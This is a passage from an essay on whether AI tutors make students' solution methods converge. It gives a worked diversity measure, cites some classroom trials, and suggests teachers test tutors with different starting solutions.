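Hints also point students toward a particular method. Suppose a student begins to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by looking for two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to 5. If the tutor's instructions contain a model solution that uses the quadratic formula, its first hint may be to identify a, b and c. The student then drops an approach that was about to work and switches to the one everyone else is learning.

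To see what a class gains and loses in this way, we can count its methods among the correct answers only. If pₖ is the share of correct answers that use method k, the effective number of methods is:

M = 1 / Σ pₖ²

M is 3 when three methods are equally common and close to 1 when nearly everyone uses the same one. Suppose 15 of 30 students solve the equation without a tutor, five by each of three methods. With a tutor, 27 solve it, 24 with the formula and three by factorising. The number of correct answers has almost doubled, but M has fallen from 3 to about 1.2. Many teachers would accept that trade-off in a remedial class. It would be worse in a course on proof, where students are supposed to learn that a problem can be approached in several ways.

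Some evidence goes against the objection. In the Bocconi trial, all the students in classes trained in causal reasoning learned the same method, yet their core ideas ended up further from those of other students. A general method for testing one's own ideas may leave students more room to differ than a set of steps leading to one answer. The structured prompt that Inoshita and colleagues used also made the depth of arguments more varied, though perhaps only because the model's own output varied.

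A tutor doesn't have to give every student the same problems either. In an experiment described in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, two groups used the same AI tutor. One group got a fixed sequence of problems, and for the other an algorithm adjusted the difficulty to each student. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam. The students may still all have used the same methods on problems of different difficulty.

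How far the objection applies probably depends on the instructions developers give the tutor. It is most plausible for a maths tutor built around one model solution, and less plausible for an assistant that comments on essays without a preferred thesis. It also applies to human teachers, who often teach a single method and are suspicious of other approaches when marking. The main difference is that a shared tutor could teach the same preferred method to a thousand classes at once. The trial at 19 universities partly avoided this, since students taking several courses with such assistants would use a differently designed one in each, although everyone in a class still shared the same one.

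Teachers can check for convergence before a course starts. *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (Medzerian, 2026) reports advice from Stephen Aguilar, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, that teachers put their own assignments into popular chatbots and see what happens. To test a tutor, they could enter the beginnings of two or three different but sound solutions, or drafts with opposing theses, and see whether its hints help develop each one or steer them all toward the same solution or thesis.
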